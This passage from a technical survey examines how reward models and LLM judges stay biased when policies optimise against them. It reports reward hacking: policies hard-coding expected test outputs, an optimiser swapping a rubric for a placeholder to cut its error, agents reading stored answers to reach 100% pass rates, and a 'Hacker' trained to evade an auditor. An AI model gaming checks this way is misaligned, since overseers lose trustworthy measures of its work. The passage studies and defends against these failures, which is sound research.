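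It would be unfair to treat all this as 30 failures, because a paper that claims a lower correlation with length and a higher win rate has supported its claim if it reports both. The standard also comes from the same paper as the survey, so developers of earlier methods couldn't have known it. That paper's own experiments don't meet the standard either, since the GRPO runs used a single reference policy and the re-test of LOESS and the probe tracked only length.

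The standard is fair for the stronger claim that a corrected judge is safe to optimise against. That claim covers answers that don't exist at the time of the audit, so a lower correlation on existing answers is weak support for it. Much of the missing evidence would also take little work to collect. A developer who already has both versions of the judge can run best-of-N with each and compare a few features of the selected answers. Repeated training runs and a trustworthy measure of true reward would take more.

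Method developers can't supply all of this evidence alone. Every reward-model benchmark in the survey uses fixed answers. Leaderboards such as length-controlled AlpacaEval score a policy's own answers, but they don't report drift in other features.

### True reward without an answer key

Developers need judges most for tasks that have no answer key. The trivia questions in the GRPO experiment have an answer key, but the policies trained on a different task.

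The obvious substitute is another AI judge. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about search and retrieval systems, argues that a judge used to build systems can't also validate them. Suppose the relevant documents for a query are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 then gets a perfect score, however good or bad it is. Similarly, a judge may agree well with human assessors when developers first test it, but once they build its signals into their systems, the leaderboard begins to measure how closely a system matches the judge.

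According to the essay, the usual safeguards don't solve this because developers can train against a panel of judges as easily as against one, and judges from different companies were trained on much of the same text. The essay calls for new human judgments of the current systems in every evaluation cycle. It concedes that optimising towards a judge often produces improvements that human assessors confirm, and it objects to using the judge as proof of those improvements, not to using it in training.

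To test a corrected judge, the measure of true reward should share as little as possible with the judge's score. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who trained a policy against a rubric and then had judges without the rubric compare it with the starting model. These judges rated the trained policy higher only for completeness, and lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows how a policy can improve on the training criteria while getting worse in almost every other respect.

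Human raters are less independent than the essay suggests. Reward models learn from human comparisons, so a policy that exploits a reward model may be exploiting the raters' weaknesses. People tend to prefer longer answers and answers that match their beliefs. Lamparth and colleagues describe two related studies. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that raters are less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers more convincingly, and that human approval rose while correctness barely changed.

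Bias in the raters matters most when it concerns a feature that has drifted. Suppose a correction lowers true reward by 0.10 and raises stated confidence by three points, and the raters add 0.05 to their rating for each point of confidence. The measured change is then −0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = +0.05, so a harmful substitution looks like a contaminated success. Even a developer who cares only about true reward therefore has reason to measure drift, because a drifting feature shows where the ratings may be misleading.

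Disagreement between raters is a different problem. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the same answers about mental health with a shared rubric. Only 9% to 30% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's ratings, depending on the criterion, reflected differences between the answers. By a standard formula, a reliable average, in which that share is at least 80%, would need about ten raters for the criterion at 30% and about forty for the one at 9%. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they worked from incompatible clinical frameworks. Averaging over more psychiatrists would make the ratings more stable, but it would blend different ideas of a good answer.

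Constant differences between raters do little harm to a comparison of two policies if each rater sees answers from both. A strict rater marks both policies down equally, so the difference cancels. But if the raters share a preference for confident answers, their scores will still favour the policy that sounds more confident.

Raters can also check specific things instead of giving an overall impression. For example, people can list in advance the facts that a good answer should contain. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* recommends such lists if an LLM couldn't reproduce them from the question alone. But lists of required content tend to favour longer answers. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt satisfied more of them. A developer who tests a length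 correction this way should also have raters count errors and irrelevant material, or the shorter answers will be at a disadvantage.

### Biases that come from the rating scale

Prompted judges and human raters often use a bounded scale, which can make a bias seem to appear or vanish. Suppose model A's answers deserve a 9 out of 10 and model B's answers a 7. As a judge, model A gives exactly these grades. Model B is a more generous judge and would add two points to both, but the scale stops at 10, so it gives 10 and 9. Model A puts its own answers two points ahead, while model B puts model A's answers only one point ahead. This one-point difference looks like self-preference, although neither judge favours its own answers.

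This calculation is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one gap from another. *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (2019), a statistics paper, states that the method's key assumption depends on the scale of the outcome, a well-known limitation that restricts its use with discrete outcomes such as grades.

The same effect can make a bias seem to disappear under optimisation. Suppose a judge grades answers out of 10 and adds one point for padding. Before optimisation, a plain answer worth 7 gets a 7 and its padded version gets an 8. If the optimised policy's plain answers are worth 10, both versions get a 10. The measured bias has fallen from one point to zero, but the judge hasn't changed, and on harder prompts padding would add a point again. Developers can check for this by reporting how many grades fall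 at the ends of the scale. They can also repeat the measurement on prompts hard enough to keep most grades away from the top.

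## Corrections designed to hold during optimisation

Developers have tried to keep judges reliable under optimisation by correcting many features at once, changing what the judge learns from, searching for new exploits, and limiting the judge's influence. Several of these methods clearly improve the optimised policies. But each protects only against the biases covered by its feature list, assumptions or training data, so developers still have to measure bias in the policies directly.

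### Correcting several features at once

A developer who fears that a length correction will make a policy overconfident can correct for confidence too. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style features, including length and the number of paragraphs. In the example with plain, padded and confident answers, correcting for padding alone lowers the average true reward from 6.98 to 6.95, but correcting for both padding and confidence raises it to 6.99.

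The result holds only if the list is complete. Suppose the reference policy also flatters the user in 3% of its answers, and plain answers make up 57% instead of 60%. A flattering answer is worth 5.0, but the judge scores it 7.25. With β still at 0.25, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Biases corrected | Padded | Confident | Flattering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no optimisation | 30% | 10% | 3% | 6.89 |
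| None | 75% | 3% | 3% | 6.93 |
| Padding | 29% | 10% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Padding and confidence | 31% | 1% | 8% | 6.82 |
| All three | 34% | 2% | 0% | 6.99 |

Correcting the judge for both padding and confidence makes the policy give fewer padded and fewer confident answers than under the original judge. But flattering answers triple and the policy becomes worse than the reference policy, so a developer who tracked only padding and confidence would wrongly report a success. Correcting two biases is slightly better than correcting one, but worse than correcting none.

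Lamparth and colleagues point out that multi-feature corrections have the same limits as single-feature ones: a fixed audit can't certify them, and a test on the policy's own answers covers only the listed features.

### Causal corrections

Causal methods aim for a judge whose score would stay the same if only an irrelevant feature changed. Training for this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, which are hard to make. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead train the score to be statistically independent of the feature, which is a weaker condition. For length, they sort answers into length bins and add a penalty to the judge's training loss when the distribution of scores differs between bins. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

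They tested the method on policies trained with PPO. In one dataset, "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version to 19.8%. (The user's suggestion in these prompts was correct, so the test measured a verbal habit more than agreement with false claims.)

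Other results show side effects. On film reviews, the conditional version reduced all three measured biases, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. In a discrimination test where lower scores are better, it lowered the average score from 0.121 to 0.084, but the score for implicit gender discrimination rose from 0.181 to 0.264.

Independence is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance the method is meant to achieve, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a judge gives long answers an extra point on half the prompts and short answers an extra point on the other half. Long and short answers then have the same distribution of scores overall, yet the judge has a length bias on every prompt. Conversely, if longer answers really are better on average, a perfect judge would violate independence, and the penalty would make that judge worse. Like the LOESS correction, the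 method can also confuse differences between prompts with bias, because the bins mix answers to different prompts.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training examples that pair a prompt with answers written for other prompts, which doesn't require a list of features. In these examples, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. A judge that simply rewards bold type would get many of these examples wrong, since the off-topic answer is often the one in bold.

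The RRM judge, based on Gemma-2-9b-it, improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Its effect on policies was much larger. With best-of-64, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. For policies trained with DPO, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3% and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Length is the only spurious feature the paper tracked in these policies, so confidence or sycophancy could have drifted.

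The method assumes that human preferences depend on how well an answer fits its prompt and on artefacts unrelated to the prompt. Sycophancy doesn't fit this division, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Liu, Xiong and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference data can't always show whether an artefact influences annotators. For example, if quality and length always rise together, a preference for either would explain the same choices.

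They claim that the added examples remove the artefacts' influence, but a biased judge could still fit all the data by checking which answer is on topic and, if both are, picking the longer one. The shorter answers suggest that training mostly avoided this solution. Pairs of equally good answers to the same prompt that differ only in style would rule it out more directly. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that Moya and colleagues (2026) proved, in a simplified model, that adding such tied pairs reduces reliance on spurious features without harming what the judge learns about quality. But someone has to establish that the two answers are equally good. Lamparth and colleagues likewise argue that causal corrections in general need experiments, trusted labels or further assumptions in addition to preference data.

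### Searching for exploits

A developer can also train a model to find exploits before the real policy does. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The Hacker is a policy rewarded for scoring highly with a fixed reward model and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good. It is trained on preferred answers from the preference data and on suspicious answers from the Hacker, including older ones so that it still detects earlier exploits.

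The developer then trains the real policy on

gated score = score × (Auditor's probability)^γ.

In one test, the Auditor gave good answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored both about equally. With γ = 2, an answer at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score and one at 0.21 keeps 4%. (The scores have to be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.)

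Ordinary PPO training raised a Llama-3.1-8B policy's sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. When trained with the gate, the policy ended at 36.4%. In a separate test on length, the gate kept answers at 157 tokens instead of 341.

The method also reduced biases that the Auditor hadn't been trained on, which is the opposite of bias substitution. An Auditor trained only on length exploits reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained only on sycophancy shortened answers from 347 to 178 tokens. But these Auditors were barely better than chance at recognising a different kind of exploit, in which a policy games the tests for its code (AUROC of 0.55 and 0.58).

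Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained judge is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. However, they freeze the Auditor before training the final policy, so that policy could in principle learn to get around it too. Its main advantage is that it has already faced a model trained to evade it. The main results have no confidence intervals and don't cover the policies' expressed confidence.

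Automated searches, such as the one by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, can also find biases that a developer hadn't listed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a judge's scores and keeps those that pass a test on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six likely biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining three reward models on examples of the biases improved their results on two bias benchmarks, but these use fixed answers, so they don't show whether the improvement holds under optimisation.

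*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data instead of a judge. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, it found that preferred answers were linked to length and to apologetic refusals, without being told to look for either. On one of the six subsets, none of its 95 candidates was significant. That subset may have no surface pattern to exploit, or it may have one that the method can't express.

### Refitting the judge on fresh answers

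When the policy's answers shift, the most direct response is to collect the new answers, label them and train the judge on them before continuing. Singh and colleagues found that further training on newer models' answers can restore much of a judge's lost accuracy. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers reduced the final policy's sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 43.1%.

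But the policy changes again after each refit. The rows of the table with flattering answers can be read as successive rounds. In the first round, the developer finds that 75% of answers are padded and corrects the judge's bias towards padding. Only about 3% of answers are flattering, so the judge's error on them, which is its largest, is easy to miss. Confident answers then return to 10%, and the second round corrects the bias towards those. Flattering answers are now at 8%, and a developer who stops here, with both known biases apparently fixed, ends up with a worse policy than before the first round. Only a third round, aimed at flattering answers, makes the policy better than it was at the start. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a round without proper checks can move a bias, which the next round then takes as its target.

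More rounds of labelling don't correct a bias that the annotators share. If they prefer confident answers, the judge learns that preference again from each new set of labels. A judge refitted only on recent answers may also lose what it learned about older exploits, so the developer should keep some examples of them in the training data.

### Reweighting the judge's training data

Instead of collecting new comparisons, a developer can change how much each existing one counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimate which training pairs teach a reward model to rely on style. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit its training data fairly well. If the copies that fit a particular pair best tend to do badly on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight would probably hurt performance on the benchmark. They call this effect the pair's susceptibility:

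susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss).

Their benchmark, RM-Bench, presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. A judge that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. They use the susceptibilities to compute weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and then retrain the judge. They swap the labels of pairs with a negative weight.

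The table shows accuracy in percent for a judge based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five training runs. The version with 15 targets sets separate targets for each of five subject areas. It swaps the labels of 18.1% of the pairs, while the version with three targets swaps 5.3%.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
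| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

Some loss of accuracy on Easy is expected, because style helped the original judge get many of those comparisons right. On chat prompts, the three-target version closed the gap between Easy and Hard (65.5% and 65.9%), but accuracy on Normal was higher, at 74.3%. Style may therefore still sway individual verdicts, with preferences for and against elaborate answers cancelling out on average.

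The three-target version also damaged the judge's handling of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell by 44.1 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The reweighting had given these pairs little influence because it classed them as examples of length bias. Restoring their weight to 1 reduced the loss to 13.3 points and kept the gain on Hard. A policy trained against the damaged judge might well have learned to refuse harmless requests.

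This side effect was found because RM-Bench tests for it. The correction was also defined using RM-Bench, so improvement on that benchmark is partly a result of how the correction was made. All the results are for fixed answers. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, but the resulting weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family.

### Limiting the optimiser

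Ensembles average the scores of several reward models, so errors that differ between them partly cancel. Suppose four models each overrate padding by half a point and also have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging halves the standard deviation to 0.5, but the ensemble still overrates padding by half a point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models by optimised policies but did not eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

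According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work has reduced the computation ensembles need or made them more varied, for instance by sharing most of the network between members, averaging the members' weights into one model, or combining specialised experts. However, members trained on the same biased comparisons are still likely to share the bias.

A tighter limit on how far the policy may move protects against unknown biases too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, links the size of the limit to the quality of the judge. Let *r* be the correlation between score and true reward on the reference policy's answers. If both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then

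score = *r* × true reward + √(1 − *r*²) × error,

where the error is uncorrelated with the true reward on those answers. Optimisation can raise the score through either part. But the average error can rise by at most √χ², where χ² is the average of (new probability / reference probability − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. It follows that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*.

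The worse the judge, the stronger the penalty has to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the standard deviation of the score times √(1 − *r*²).

For normally distributed scores, the guarantee covers best-of-4 but not best-of-8 when *r* = 0.6, and best-of-32 but not best-of-64 when *r* = 0.9. The guarantee is conservative, so stronger selection may still improve the answers.

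χ² is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to rare answers that become common. In the earlier example, an answer with a quirk that the judge likes rose from one in 10,000 to about 9%. That adds roughly 81 to χ² but only 0.6 to the KL divergence. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, limits on how far the policy's distribution of situations and actions could move gave higher true reward than limits on its action probabilities alone. Penalties based on χ² often did better than KL penalties.

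To use the formula, a developer must estimate *r*, which requires some measure of true reward. The formula also compares the optimised policy with the reference policy, not with the policy that optimising against the uncorrected judge would have produced. A correction could therefore satisfy the limit and still cause bias substitution.

### Programmatic checks beside the judge

A developer can also let fixed rules overrule the judge. In Wahi (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimiser is a language model that rewrites another model's instructions, but it exploits flawed scores much as a policy in training does. In one early run, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's five-point ratings of code closer to reference ratings, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each one. The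 average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system accepted the placeholder as an improvement.

In Wahi's later design, a change takes effect only if it passes both the mechanical checks and an LLM review, and it stays only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall. The design also includes test cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi had seen agents reach a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers when their real rate was 68%.

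Such checks are reliable for properties that a program can verify, such as whether a rating is present. They do little to catch answers that are well formed and confident but wrong. On Wahi's free-form tasks, an LLM judge also decides whether a case passes, so its biases affect the pass rate. The optimiser receives the reviewer's objections and may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving performance on the task. The evidence comes from one developer's systems, with test suites of at most 100 cases and one run per pass rate.

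Policies can also exploit programmatic checks. In the coding experiments by Beigi and colleagues, policies could pass visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, and PPO training raised the rate of this gaming from 3.8% to 56.9%. The checks need to include tests that the policy can't see or alter.

### Safety gained and improvement lost

Beigi and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same policy, so their results allow a rough comparison of the trade-offs. The table covers sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns show how much of the rise in sycophancy under ordinary PPO each method prevented and how much of the gain in helpfulness it gave up.

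| Method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Rise in sycophancy prevented | Gain in helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 0% | 0% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 41% | 26% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 53% | 36% |
| Judge retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 73% | 26% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 93% | 2% |

The methods that use examples of exploits did better than the general limits. Retraining the judge prevented far more sycophancy than the KL penalty for the same loss of helpfulness. But the table shows only one setting of each method, and a stronger KL penalty would presumably prevent more sycophancy and reduce helpfulness further. The comparison also favours targeted methods, because it measures an exploit that the Hacker had been able to practise.

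General limits are more useful against biases that nobody has found. In the example with flattering answers, a developer who keeps the policy at the reference gets an average true reward of 6.89. This is higher than the reward from correcting one or two of the three biases and then optimising (6.80 and 6.82), but lower than the 6.99 possible with a complete correction. A developer who can measure true reward on the policy's answers can tell whether the correction is complete enough to loosen the limit safely. Without that measurement, a tight limit is safer, even though it may also prevent real improvements.
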